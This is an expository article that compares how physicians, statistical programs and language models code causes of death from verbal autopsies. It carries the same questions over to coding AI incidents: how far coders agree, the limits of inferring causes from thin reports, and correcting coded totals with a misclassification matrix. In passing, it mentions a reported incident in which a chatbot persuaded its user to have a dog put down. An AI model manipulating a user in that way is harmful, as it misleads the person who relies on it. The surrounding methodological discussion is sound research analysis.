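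InterVA-4's totals for adults were no better than guessing, even though its shorter list of causes should have given it an advantage over the others. It recognised 75% of children's pneumonia deaths, compared with Tariff's 14%, but only because it also attributed so many other deaths to pneumonia. Its estimate of pneumonia's share was wrong by 33 percentage points on average.

The researchers blamed InterVA's poor results on several of its features, including its assumption that symptoms are independent, its use of only some of the questions, and its reliance on expert opinion instead of data. When they imposed the same restrictions on Simplified Symptom Pattern, its performance fell to InterVA's level, which is good evidence that the restrictions caused the poor results.

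Five years later, Jha and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They randomly assigned 9,374 deaths in Indian villages to be coded by physicians or by six programs. Randomisation made the two groups of deaths similar, so a large difference in the cause fractions had to come from the coding. Their main measure, concordance, is CSMF accuracy calculated with the physicians' cause fractions in place of the true ones. A separate pair of physicians also coded the deaths in the programs' group, which allowed a death-by-death comparison.

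| Coder | Concordance with physicians' cause fractions, adults | Adult deaths given the same cause as the separate physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Separate physicians | 84% | |
| InterVA-4 | 80% | 53% |
| InSilicoVA with InterVA's probabilities | 77% | 51% |
| InSilicoVA trained on PHMRC deaths | 66% | 31% |
| SmartVA (a version of Tariff) | 57% | 47% |
| Naive Bayes | 50% | 22% |
| King and Lu's method (totals only) | 44% | |

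The programs' average concordance was 62%. InterVA-4's totals were within four percentage points of the separate physicians' totals, but it disagreed with them about nearly half of the individual deaths.

SmartVA did better on individual deaths than its concordance suggests. It left 40% of adult deaths without a specific cause, compared with under 2% for the physicians. It must therefore have agreed with the separate physicians on roughly three-quarters of the deaths for which it named a cause. A health ministry might prefer a program that names no cause when it is uncertain, but a program's concordance is no higher for doing so.

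### Why the ranking changed

The PHMRC comparison measured how often a coder found the cause that the hospital had established, while the Indian trial measured how closely a program's totals matched those of physicians. A program can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If strokes cause 30 of 100 deaths and heart attacks cause 70, but physicians mistake half of the strokes for heart attacks, a program that identified every cause correctly would not match the physicians' totals.

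| Coder | Strokes | Heart attacks | Score against physicians | Score against the true causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that makes the physicians' mistake | 15 | 85 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| A program that gets every death right | 30 | 70 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

InterVA may have benefited from this in India, because its probabilities come from clinical experts who probably share many of the physicians' assumptions. The 84% figure for the separate physicians has the same weakness.

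The choice of standard also affects how programs are calibrated. Rao and colleagues cite an international recommendation that physicians review at least a sample of deaths to calibrate the programs' diagnoses. In the example, adjusting the perfect program to match the physicians would make it worse.

The programs' training also differed. In the PHMRC comparison, the three best programs were trained on other deaths at the same six sites, whereas InterVA-4 used its experts' table. In India, the trained programs had been trained on hospital deaths in four countries but were used on deaths in villages, where 70% of people had died at home and families may have described the same diseases differently.

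Training probably also explains the uneven results of King and Lu's method, which estimates cause fractions without coding individual deaths. Desai, Aleksandrowicz and colleagues (2014), in *Performance of four computer-coded verbal autopsy methods for cause of death assignment*, compared four programs with physician coding of more than 24,000 deaths, and this method came first with an average CSMF accuracy of 91%. They had trained it on a random part of each collection of deaths and tested it on the rest, so the two parts had almost the same mix of causes, which tends to inflate scores. In India, where it lacked this advantage, the method came last for adults.

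The narrative seems to explain less of the difference. Physicians in the Indian trial's main group could read one, while the programs' interviews had none, which may have hurt SmartVA because it normally counts words in the narrative. But the separate physicians had no narrative either and still reached 84%.

Neither study shows which coder a ministry should use for deaths at home. The Indian trial covered such deaths, but only the PHMRC comparison had reference causes, and almost none of its deaths occurred at home. Jha and colleagues say it would be misleading to call physicians a gold standard. Their trial does show that the choice of program can greatly change estimates of what a population dies from. Physicians attributed 17% of adult deaths to ischaemic heart disease, the most common cause, while the programs' figures ranged from 4% to 13%.

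### Training data or algorithm logic

One program may beat another because of its method of calculation or because of its information about which symptoms go with which causes. A program with a clever method can do worse than a crude one that has better information. According to *Verbal Autopsy in Civil Registration and Vital Statistics* (2019), almost all published comparisons fail to separate the effects of method and information.

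Clark, Li and McCormick (2018), in *Quantifying the Contributions of Training Data and Algorithm Logic*, tried to separate these effects. They took five versions of Tariff, InterVA and InSilicoVA and replaced the experts' probabilities with ones calculated from PHMRC deaths, so that every program used the same training data. They trained each version on the adult deaths from one of the six sites and tested it on the deaths from one site, covering all 36 combinations of training and test site, which gave 180 results for each performance measure. They calculated how much of the variation in these results was associated with the training site and how much with the program.

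Every program did best when the training and test deaths came from the same site, even after the researchers varied the mix of causes. This exaggerates the value of local data, because the same-site tests used the same deaths the programs had learned from. Clark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the same-site tests. The training site then explained more of the variation than the program did on three of the four measures, all but CCC. When they also varied the mix of causes in the test deaths, the training site mattered about as much as the program or more on those three measures.

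The experiment suggests that training data matter a great deal, but it may understate the importance of the method, because four of the five versions were variants of InterVA and InSilicoVA, which are closely related. A comparison that included Random Forest or a language model might have shown larger differences between programs.

In the Indian trial, unsuitable data distorted one of InSilicoVA's estimates. The algorithm attributed 28% of adult deaths to road accidents when it used probabilities from the PHMRC deaths, but 7% when it used InterVA's table. The physicians' figure was 6%. The 28% cannot be right, because only 16% of the families in that group had reported an injury of any kind.

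Training on data from the same country did not reliably solve the problem. When Jha and colleagues trained the programs only on PHMRC's Indian deaths, adult concordance rose from 44% to 57% for King and Lu's method and from 66% to 68% for InSilicoVA, but fell from 50% to 37% for Naive Bayes. The Indian collection was smaller and still consisted of hospital deaths. Clark and colleagues recommend building an archive of deaths with known causes from every population where people use verbal autopsy. Including home deaths would first require a way to establish their causes.

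### Language models as coders

Large language models can read the family's narrative, which most older programs ignore, and they don't need to be trained on coded deaths. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested models that newer ones have since surpassed.

Chen, McCormick and colleagues (2025), in *LAVA*, gave GPT-5 a list of permitted causes and the interviews, including the narratives, for 11,978 PHMRC deaths. It named the reference cause for 48.6% of adults, 50.5% of children and 53.5% of newborns, although an appendix gives 60% to 80% for newborns. Chen and colleagues report a 5% to 10% improvement over older statistical programs.

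GPT-5's advantage was smaller for the totals. Its average CSMF accuracy for adults was 0.73, compared with 0.71 for a recent statistical program, and a statistical correction raised GPT-5's score to 0.77. These scores are not comparable with Tariff's in the earlier PHMRC study, because Chen and colleagues used each site's actual mix of causes instead of 500 artificial mixes. The results also don't show whether GPT-5 outperforms physicians, because the 48.6% is a share of all adult deaths, whereas the physicians' CCC of 42.2% gives every cause equal weight.

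GPT-5 had the same strengths and weaknesses as physicians. Depending on the site, it recognised 65% to 94% of maternal deaths, but only 12% to 38% of adult pneumonia deaths and 6% to 45% of diabetes deaths. The instructions may have contributed to the poor result for diabetes. They told the model to look for the underlying cause, but also ranked the "immediate mechanism" of death first among the things to consider. In a worked example, a man's diabetes was dismissed as "not terminal".

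Wen and colleagues compared language models with physicians on 6,939 deaths in Sierra Leone. They measured how often each model and the physicians chose the same cause, adjusted for guessing (partial chance-corrected concordance). GPT-5 scored 0.71, GPT-4 0.61 and GPT-3.5 0.56, while InterVA-5 and InSilicoVA both scored 0.44. GPT-5 also came closest to the physicians on the share of deaths from each cause, with a cause-specific mortality fraction (CSMF) accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.74 to 0.79 for the others.

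These figures measure agreement, and the choice of deaths probably raised them. Wen and colleagues kept only deaths on which two physicians had agreed from the start, which removed 42% of the original sample and presumably most of the hardest cases. The language models also read the narratives, as the physicians did, while the older programs used only the questionnaire. The language models did not always give the same cause when asked about the same death again.

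The models' agreement with physicians varied widely by cause of death. All five models scored between 0.79 and 0.99 for maternal deaths, but none scored above 0.50 for adult malaria, even though the physicians had often agreed with each other about it. The models could have missed real malaria, or the physicians could have diagnosed it too readily. GPT-5 agreed with the physicians much more often about malaria in children, scoring 0.82.

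Carshon-Marsh, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of verbal autopsy using a large language model*, used a much stronger standard, the causes that CHAMPS panels had determined with the help of tissue samples. They tested GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-5, on the deaths of children from six African countries. The data did not include the families' narratives, so the researchers turned the questionnaire answers into short texts for the model. For 862 children aged one month to five years, the main results for infections were as follows.

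| Cause according to the panel | GPT-4o | InSilicoVA | InterVA-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 46% | 30% | 23% |
| Pneumonia | 17% | 56% | 23% |
| HIV/AIDS | 56% | 26% | 25% |
| Diarrhoeal diseases | 57% | 53% | 52% |

GPT-4o found more of the malaria deaths partly because it diagnosed malaria more often. Only 37% of its malaria diagnoses were correct, compared with 52% of InterVA-5's. The texts also included positive test results for malaria, HIV and tuberculosis, which may have helped GPT-4o identify two of the causes in the table.

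GPT-4o's overall CSMF accuracy in this study was only 0.36, and the older programs scored 0.07 and 0.08, far below what guessing usually achieves. InSilicoVA's score for individual deaths was 0.02, which is hard to reconcile with the table, where its correct answers for these four causes alone amount to about 16% of all 862 deaths. The overall scores may be based on much more detailed disease codes, so that a program could name the right disease without matching the panel's code. The results for each cause are probably a better guide than the overall scores.

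### The limit set by the interview

A better reader can use more of the information in an interview but cannot recover information that isn't there. The two-cause example shows how this limits accuracy. If 1,000 children die in that district, and the two symptoms are independent once the cause is known, their families will answer as follows.

| Symptoms reported | Malaria deaths | Pneumonia deaths | Best answer |
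|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 162 | 288 | Pneumonia |
| Fever only | 378 | 32 | Malaria |
| Cough only | 18 | 72 | Pneumonia |
| Neither | 42 | 8 | Malaria |

A coder who always chose the more likely disease would classify 780 of the 1,000 deaths correctly (288 + 378 + 72 + 42). The other 220 families gave the same answers as families whose children had died of the other disease, so no physician or program could do better from these two questions. Also asking about difficult breathing would raise the maximum to about 820, given the probabilities used earlier.

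Nobody knows the maximum for a real interview. GPT-5 also had the narratives, so its lead over the older programs could come partly from extra information and may not mean that they fell well short of that maximum. *Leveraging Language Models and Machine Learning in Verbal Autopsy Analysis* (Chu, 2025) found that language models reading only the narratives of South African interviews outperformed InSilicoVA, which used only the questions. Combining the two worked better still, so each must contain useful information that the other lacks.

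The CHAMPS study comes closer to comparing methods given the same information, since GPT-4o's texts came mostly from the questionnaire. Across the four causes in the table above, GPT-4o was correct for roughly 43% of deaths and InSilicoVA for about 39%. GPT-4o made different mistakes, but not many fewer. A stronger model might do better, though pneumonia and malaria would still produce many of the same questionnaire answers.

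More informative interviews seem to improve accuracy at least as much as better readers do. In the PHMRC data, GPT-5 was right for 49.4% of deaths with narratives of up to 250 characters and 63.2% of those with more than 1,000. Adult narratives averaged 175 words in Bohol, in the Philippines, and 12 in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, and GPT-5 was more accurate in Bohol.

| Cause of adult death | Bohol | Dar es Salaam |
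|---|---|---|
| Road accidents | 94% | 81% |
| Drowning | 75% | 78% |
| Stroke | 82% | 65% |
| Cirrhosis | 87% | 30% |
| Tuberculosis | 73% | 35% |
| Falls | 76% | 27% |
| Pneumonia | 29% | 12% |

A short account is enough to identify a drowning, but cirrhosis seems to require more detail. Narrative length may not be the whole explanation, because the sites also differed in other ways. For instance, families with more to tell may have had more contact with doctors, and their longer accounts may have included a doctor's diagnosis.

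Chu used physicians' judgments of whether each interview contained enough information to identify the cause of death. Both physicians and programs were less accurate when it did not. But longer accounts don't remove the difficulty for every disease. Even in Bohol, GPT-5 recognised only 29% of deaths from pneumonia and 22% of those from heart attacks.

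## People and language models coding AI incidents

Hospital diagnoses and tissue samples let researchers check how well physicians and programs interpret a family's account. People who code AI incidents rarely have comparable evidence, so most studies of their work measure how often two coders agree. The AIID has still adopted a procedure for inferring technical causes that the reports may not mention.

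### Working back from a mistranslation

The procedure belongs to the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, which Pittaras and McGregor designed for reports with little technical detail (*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, 2022). Its three lists of labels cover a system's goal, the methods its developers used to build it and the technical causes of its failure. Unlike verbal autopsy coders, who pick from a fixed list, GMF coders can add a label when an incident needs one.

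The worked example is AIID incident 72, in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them". Entries below that begin with "perhaps" are illustrations, not labels from the paper.

| Step | What the coder does | Incident 72 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the system's goal from the reports | Translation |
| 2 | Retrieves earlier incidents with the same goal | Other translation failures |
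| 3 | Gathers what specialists know about such systems | How companies build translation software and where it tends to fail |
| 4 | Infers the likely methods | Perhaps a neural network trained on pairs of translated texts |
| 5 | Retrieves earlier incidents that involved those methods | Perhaps failures of similar networks |
| 6 | Infers the likely failure causes | Perhaps too little informal Arabic in the training data |

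The goal is the only item that comes solely from the reports. A coder can reach the conclusion in the last row even if no journalist mentioned training data, because specialists know that translation software often struggles with informal language.

The coder marks each label as "known" or "potential", attaches the passages that support it and can add a comment explaining the reasoning. For failure causes, the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines "known" as almost certainly contributing to the failure and "potential" as probably contributing. Both words describe how sure the coder is, so a coder can mark a cause as known without anyone having examined the system.

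As of 2022, coders with doctoral-level expertise had labelled 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. They marked 51% of their labels as only potential. They gave the average incident 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes, so they assigned the most labels to causes, which they could observe least. The share of potential labels was probably higher than 51% for causes, because that figure includes goals, which are nearly always known. If every goal was known, about 61% of the method and cause labels were only potential.

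Paeth and colleagues counted GMF labels on 188 of more than 750 incidents by 2024, about a quarter. The database now publishes counts for the most common labels but no total. If coders had added none since 2024, the labels would cover about 12% of the 1,618 incident numbers in use by July 2026. Coders have recorded self-driving as the known goal in 37 incidents and chatbots in only 18, which suggests they have labelled few recent incidents.

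The most common known cause, with 68 incidents, is "generalization failure", which roughly means that a system did badly on inputs unlike its training data. This label may often be correct, but it adds little to the observation that the system handled a new kind of input incorrectly.

### How one guess can spread

Pittaras and McGregor describe the labels on earlier incidents as "informative priors" for new ones. This is reasonable if somebody has established what caused the earlier incidents. InterVA's users do something similar when they enter how common malaria is in their district. But if the earlier labels are guesses, the next coder may mistake them for evidence.

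Suppose translation failures are equally likely to come from poor training data or a wrong language setting. A database contains ten such failures, and coders have blamed training data for nine, mostly by following the first coder's guess. A new report then contains a detail that is twice as likely to appear if the setting was wrong than if the training data was poor.

| Starting point | Odds before the detail (data : setting) | Odds after it | Conclusion |
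|---|---|---|---|
| The true shares | 1 : 1 | 1 : 2 | Setting, 67% |
| The earlier labels | 9 : 1 | 9 : 2 | Training data, 82% |

The second coder blames training data although the new evidence points to the setting. The database then has ten training-data labels out of eleven, so the next coder will need even stronger evidence to blame the setting. After 50 incidents, the labels may look very consistent, but much of that consistency will come from one guess.

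GMF offers some protection because later coders can see that a label was only potential and read the reasons for it. Paeth and colleagues also describe how editors and experts review labels and upgrade or downgrade them. But upgrading a label because it fits earlier incidents would make the problem worse. It would be safer to use an earlier cause as a guide only if someone with access to the system had confirmed it, although coders would then have far fewer incidents to learn from.

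### Ten incidents, two reviewers and eight models

GMF's early figures do not include how often two coders chose the same labels. The team behind the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses language models to classify the AIID's incidents, measured agreement in a small pilot. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the reports on ten incidents and classified each incident in five ways, including the severity of the harm and the level of risk under the European Union's AI Act. They then discussed their differences and reached a consensus. The team compared eight language models' classifications with that consensus.

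For the two ratings with ordered levels, the team used quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. A disagreement between 1 and 4 therefore counts nine times as much as one between 1 and 2. Kappa was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for EU risk level, although the reviewers had the same reports and instructions. MIT suggests that incomplete reports, differences in experience and the need for judgement all contributed. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between people coding harms in the AIID but did not eliminate it, partly because coders bring different cultural and personal experiences to the task.

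Under the original instructions, several models matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on three of the five classifications. The models did much worse on EU risk level, where four of the eight agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. The team then had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, read the models' explanations for their ratings and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on every classification.

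The team developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents it used to test them, so the improvement may not carry over to other incidents. MIT plans to keep a separate set of incidents for later checks. Ten incidents is also a very small sample, so on three of the classifications, changing the answer for one incident moves the share of matching answers by ten percentage points.

The human baseline was also easier to beat than it sounds, because the team compared the reviewers with each other but compared the models with the consensus. Suppose two reviewers agree on six of ten incidents and settle the other four by adopting each reviewer's answer twice. Each reviewer then matches the consensus on eight incidents, so a model that matches it on seven exceeds the human baseline of six while doing worse than either reviewer.

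### What "causal" means in the tracker

Every model comfortably passed the baseline on the classification called "causal". Mylius (2025) explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that it covers the same three questions as RiskNet's "causal" labels: human or AI, intentional or unintentional, and before or after deployment. At Glendale, the answers would presumably be AI, unintentional and after deployment, whether the scanner missed a card, the file contained the wrong names or the display froze. A model can therefore do very well on this test without being able to identify a technical cause.

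Severity is easier to check against a report than a technical cause is, but Mylius still found, in spot-checks of an earlier version of the tracker, that about 20% of incidents may have had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

MIT concludes that the models have "comparable accuracy to the human baseline". But the benchmark was a consensus between people who had read the same reports and whom the team had told not to use outside information. This fairly tests how well a model reads but, like FAIL's test of GPT-3.5, cannot reveal errors in the reports.

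### Perfect agreement and 55% accuracy

Suppose two coders read 100 incident reports. In 40 of them, the report correctly states the cause, and both coders record it. The other 60 reports contain nothing about the cause. Both coders assume that AI failures are usually the model's fault, so they blame the model in all 60 cases and are correct in 15 of them.

| What the report contains | Incidents | Coders agree | Coders are right |
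|---|---|---|---|
| The correct cause | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Nothing about the cause | 60 | 60 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 55 |

The two coders agree on every incident but are right about only 55% of them. Correcting for chance agreement does not expose the errors, because kappa is also 1 when two coders give identical answers that include several causes. The total for each cause may be less accurate than the individual answers. If the model was at fault in ten of the 40 well-reported incidents, it caused 25 of the 100 failures, but the coders attribute 70 to it.

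A third coder might code the 60 uninformative reports as undetermined. This coder would make no false claims but would agree with the other two on only 40% of incidents. Choosing coders by how often they agree would therefore exclude the most careful of the three.

Low agreement between coders tells us more about their accuracy than high agreement does. If each incident has only one right answer and two coders disagree on 30% of incidents, at least one of them is wrong on each of those, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 85%. High agreement doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy, because both coders can choose the same wrong answer.

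Asking the same model again is an even weaker check, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. A program that blamed the AI model for every incident would score 100% on consistency. In the MIT pilot, Opus 4.6 was the most consistent model, giving the same answer on 94% of repeated runs on average.

Coders can also agree because they follow the same rule for filling gaps. When Li and colleagues could not tell whether an incident had done any harm, they assumed the worst case. One report described a chatbot that had persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong. The rule makes coding more consistent, but it can't establish whether the dog could have been saved.

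### Agreement on what happened and on why

The newest studies suggest that coders agree more readily on what a system did than on why it failed. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had Claude Sonnet 5 inspect transcripts of twelve language models solving mathematics problems in eleven languages. Native speakers also judged 179 of the transcripts. They and Sonnet almost always agreed on whether the final answer was correct (kappa 0.93), but barely agreed on whether the model had noticed an important detail and then dropped or misused it (kappa 0.09). These coders had the problem, the correct answer and the model's written reasoning, which is far more than a news report contains.

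Much of the disagreement came from the instructions. Two native speakers agreed fairly well about the dropped details (kappa 0.66, excluding unclear cases). When Sonnet received the same wording and example as the humans, its agreement with the second group of speakers rose from 0.15 to 0.64. A low kappa therefore does not prove that a kind of failure is impossible to recognise, because coders may be using different definitions.

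Beesetty also found that half of the failures had evidence for more than one category. The program gave each failure the first category that fitted, so the order of its tests largely determined the totals. Across all possible orders, the share of failures assigned to dropped details ranged from 26% to 76%.

Translation errors caused some of the supposed reasoning failures. In one pair of problems, the Bengali and Chinese translations had lost an essential clause, so the question no longer matched its official answer. For that pair, Sonnet reported dropped details about four times as often as the native speakers did, compared with 1.2 times as often elsewhere. A coder of AI incidents could similarly blame a model for faulty data that an operator had given it.

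Agreement can be high when coders only have to identify the type of risk or the companies involved. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) covers 1,901 incidents from three databases. On a sample of 100, one of the study's coders reached a kappa of 0.92 with a human across all the labels. Its two coders agreed closely on the type of risk (0.88 to 0.90 over three runs) but less consistently on which organisation had deployed the system (0.66 to 0.84). The study did not code technical causes, which should be harder to agree on than the deployer, because a report usually names the deployer if anyone knows it.

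In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded how systems had failed in 1,331 incidents involving children. Two people coded the incidents independently, then resolved their differences. On a sample of 150, their initial agreement was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Jiao and colleagues call their findings on failure modes provisional.

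Even 0.67 may be too high, since the team included only incidents whose reports had enough detail to code a failure mode. The coders also had particular trouble distinguishing violations of social norms from breaches of rules or regulations. Those two failure modes account for 625 of the 1,331 incidents (47%), so a slightly different reading of the definitions could change the totals considerably. Neither is a technical fault that an engineer could find in the system.

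### When several models vote

One remedy for an unreliable language model is to ask several models and take a vote. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, tried this on 6,639 incidents. OWASP is a community of software security specialists that publishes a ranking of security risks. Three models sorted each incident into one of 20 risks or marked it as out of scope. A human reviewer labelled 1,200 incidents from the text alone, then looked at the models' votes and made a final decision. Labelling before seeing the votes made the reviewer less likely to simply follow the models.

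The models' labels were much more reliable for some categories than for others. Their label of prompt injection (hidden or malicious instructions that a model obeys) was correct 93% of the time, compared with only 13% for their label of a weakness in how a system stores and searches its data as numbers. The models often confused this weakness with data tampering. Both faults can make a system retrieve the wrong material, so a short description may fit either one.

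These figures come from vulnerability databases, where engineers describe faults for other engineers. The collection also included 342 incidents from AIAAIC, which mostly read like news stories, but Lambros and Wilson did not measure how often those incidents were labeled correctly. On a separate set of 46 AI agent incidents that other specialists had compiled, the classification reproduced only 26% of the original labels.

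Lambros and Wilson also report that the classifier behind their incident ranking never used the label "out of scope", although it applied to about 38% of the human-labelled incidents. A coder that always names a cause will record some harms as technical failures when there was no technical fault. One of the newer models they tested correctly labelled about half of the out-of-scope incidents.

Human coders can also choose the same wrong kind of label. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an engineer at Meta separately classified 20 incidents and agreed on all of them. Two incidents involved legal advice or citations that a model had invented, and both coders classified them by consequence (legal liability) rather than mechanism (hallucination). Anyone using the labels to count technical causes would miss both hallucinations, despite a kappa of 1.00. Twenty incidents are too few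 to rule out regular disagreement. Two coders who differ on one incident in ten would still agree on all 20 about 12% of the time.

### Asking a model what would have happened otherwise

Some researchers ask a language model to judge causation directly. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 news reports about AI failures at work. For each report, GPT-5 judged whether the AI system had shown a trait that workers did not want, such as being imaginative when they needed it to be practical. GPT-5 then judged whether the incident would still have happened if the system had shown the opposite trait. By this test, unwanted traits caused 179 of 214 incidents (84%).

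Two researchers reviewed GPT-5's answers for 100 incidents. They agreed with each other (kappa 0.87), and their consensus agreed with GPT-5 (0.90). But they saw the model's answers before giving their own, which probably made them more likely to accept a plausible one. Neither they nor GPT-5 could rerun any of the systems to find out what would have happened.

The list of traits also limited what the model could find. The most common mismatch was a system that was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". Almost any AI system that makes mistakes fits that description, so it's unsurprising that correcting the mismatch would have prevented many incidents. An engineer couldn't tell from it whether to look at the training data, the settings or the connection to another program.

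People who work on the systems may agree more easily on what caused a failure. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 production incidents into four root causes, such as infrastructure failures and faulty model configuration. When they classified 31 of them a second time, about 90% of the labels matched (kappa 0.89). That kappa is higher than the 0.67 for incidents involving children. Better records could explain the difference, but so could a shorter list of causes with clearer boundaries. The engineers had also refined their rules after a trial round.

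Human labels used as a benchmark can be wrong even about simple facts. In *Advancing AI Incidents Classification*, Chen, Do and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, a much older model, on 17 incidents from the AIID, using their own labels as the correct answers. Two experts who did not know which labels came from the model gave its labels an average of 7.73 out of 10 on 11 incidents and the human labels 7.17 on nine. The two sets of incidents differed, so the small difference in scores means little. The researchers marked GPT-4 wrong for placing Stanford University in Stanford, because their own label was Palo Alto, but the university's postal address is in Stanford, California. Anyone can correct that label by looking up the address, but outsiders can't check a label for a fault inside a company's software this way.

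## Correcting the totals for known coding errors

A coder who often mistakes one cause for another can still produce useful totals if the mistakes follow a known pattern. Suppose a program attributes 53% of deaths to cause A and 47% to cause B. Tests against reference causes show that it correctly identifies 95% of the deaths from A but only 65% of those from B, so it wrongly assigns 35% of the B deaths to A. Fiksel, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for Verbal Autopsy Misclassification Bias in Cause-Specific Mortality Estimates*, use this example to show how an analyst can work back to the true shares. If A's true share is *x*, the program's 53% must consist of 95% of *x* plus 35% of the rest:

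0.53 = 0.95*x* + 0.35(1 − *x*)

The solution is *x* = 0.30. Cause B, which looked slightly rarer than A, actually accounts for 70% of the deaths.

King and Lu (2008), in *Verbal Autopsy Methods with Multiple Causes of Death*, trace this two-cause correction to a 1970 paper on screening for bacteria in urine. Analysts with a longer list of causes used to apply it to one cause at a time and group all the others together, which can give a wrong total if the mix of other causes changes. Suppose a coder mistakes 40% of pneumonia deaths for malaria but never mistakes a road death for malaria. If the other deaths in a test hospital are half pneumonia and half road accidents, the coder wrongly calls 20% of them malaria. In a village where 80% of the other deaths are pneumonia, the figure is 32%, even though the coder's error rate for each cause is the same. King and Lu also point out that separately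 corrected shares add up to 100% only by chance. Correcting all the causes together avoids both problems.

### Solving for three causes

Suppose a coder reads news reports and assigns each AI incident to one of three causes: an error in the model, faulty instructions to the model, or faulty integration with other software. The coder's misclassification matrix follows.

| True cause | Coded as model error | Coded as faulty instructions | Coded as faulty integration |
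|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Faulty instructions | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Faulty integration | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Each row adds up to 1. The coder blames the model too often, including for 40% of the incidents that faulty integration caused.

Suppose the true fractions are 0.20 for model error, 0.30 for faulty instructions and 0.50 for faulty integration. The incidents coded as model error then come from all three groups:

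0.20 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.46

The same calculation gives 0.29 for faulty instructions and 0.25 for faulty integration. The coder more than doubled the apparent share of model errors and halved that of faulty integration.

Gilbert, Fiksel and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Cause Calibration of Verbal Autopsy–Based Cause-Specific Mortality Estimates*, derive the general rule in the same way. If *p* is the list of true fractions, *q* the list of coded fractions and *M* the misclassification matrix, then:

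*q* = *M*ᵀ*p*

The ᵀ means that the matrix is transposed (its rows and columns swap places), because the calculation runs down the columns of the table. The analyst knows *q* from the coding and *M* from tests against reference causes, and wants *p*. Inverting the matrix gives the answer:

*p* = (*M*ᵀ)⁻¹*q*

In this example, the coder applies the integration label to 40% of integration faults and 10% of all other incidents, so 0.25 = 0.4*p*₃ + 0.1(1 − *p*₃), where *p*₃ is the true share of integration faults. That gives *p*₃ = 0.15/0.3 = 0.50. The column for faulty instructions gives 0.09/0.3 = 0.30, which leaves 0.20 for model error. The correction recovers the true fractions exactly, even though the coder was right about only 49% of the incidents.

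An analyst can correct the totals even when the coder is inaccurate, but each true cause must produce its own distinct pattern of labels. For example, if a coder labeled every model error as faulty integration and every integration fault as a model error, the analyst could correct the totals by swapping them.

### How a small error can ruin the answer

In practice, analysts have to estimate the matrix from a limited number of reference cases. Suppose they have 20 incidents with confirmed integration faults. The coder should label about eight of them correctly, but in roughly a quarter of such samples the number will be six or fewer. If it is six, and the coder blames the model in both of the extra errors, the last row of the matrix becomes (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The entry for correct labels is then 0.10 too low. That is about one standard error, the typical size of a chance error in a sample of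 20 (√(0.4 × 0.6/20) = 0.11).

With this row, the same coded fractions give −0.05 for model error, 0.30 for faulty instructions and 0.75 for faulty integration. The first figure is impossible because a cause can't account for a negative share of incidents.

This follows from the formula for *p*₃. If the coder correctly labels a share *s* of integration faults, then *p*₃ = 0.15/(*s* − 0.1). When *s* is close to 0.1, the divisor is small, so a slight change in *s* changes *p*₃ a lot. Every row of the next table uses the same coded fractions.

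| Estimate of *s* | Faulty integration | Model error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.325 |
| 0.4 (true value) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| 0.2 | 1.50 | −0.80 |
| 0.1 | No solution | No solution |

In the last line, the coder would use the integration label equally often whatever the true cause, so the label would carry no information. The matrix's third row would be (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the same as its first, and nobody could tell model errors from integration faults by their labels. Such a matrix is singular, meaning it has no inverse. A matrix is also singular if one row is a weighted combination of the others.

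The division also magnifies chance errors in the coded fractions. With 100 coded incidents, the coded fraction for faulty integration has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and dividing by 0.3 raises this to 14. Coding 10,000 incidents would reduce the 14 points to 1.4, but the analysts need more reference cases to make the matrix more accurate. About 100 confirmed integration faults would bring the standard error of *s* down to 5 points. Even then, with 10,000 coded incidents, the corrected share of integration faults would have a standard error of about 8 points.

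### Bayesian calibration

Fiksel and colleagues use a Bayesian model to avoid impossible answers. In outline, a program tries many combinations of true fractions and matrices, allowing only fractions that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The better a combination explains both the coder's labels on the reference cases and the coded fractions in the new data, the more weight it gets. The corrected estimate is the weighted average of the fractions. The program also reports a 95% credible interval, a range that contains the true fraction with 95% probability if the model's assumptions are right.

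In the AI example, the coder labelled six of 20 integration faults correctly, which suggests *s* = 0.30. But if the rest of the matrix is right, *s* must be at least 0.31 for any set of true fractions to produce the coded fractions. The Bayesian method therefore estimates a higher *s* and attributes the sample's low figure to chance. A simplified version of the calculation gives 15% for model error, 30% for faulty instructions and 55% for faulty integration. It assumes that the other two rows and the coded fractions are exactly right, and that all possible answers are equally likely at the start. These estimates are close to the true values, but the credible interval for faulty integration runs from about 37% to 69%, and it would be wider if the calculation allowed for errors in the other rows.

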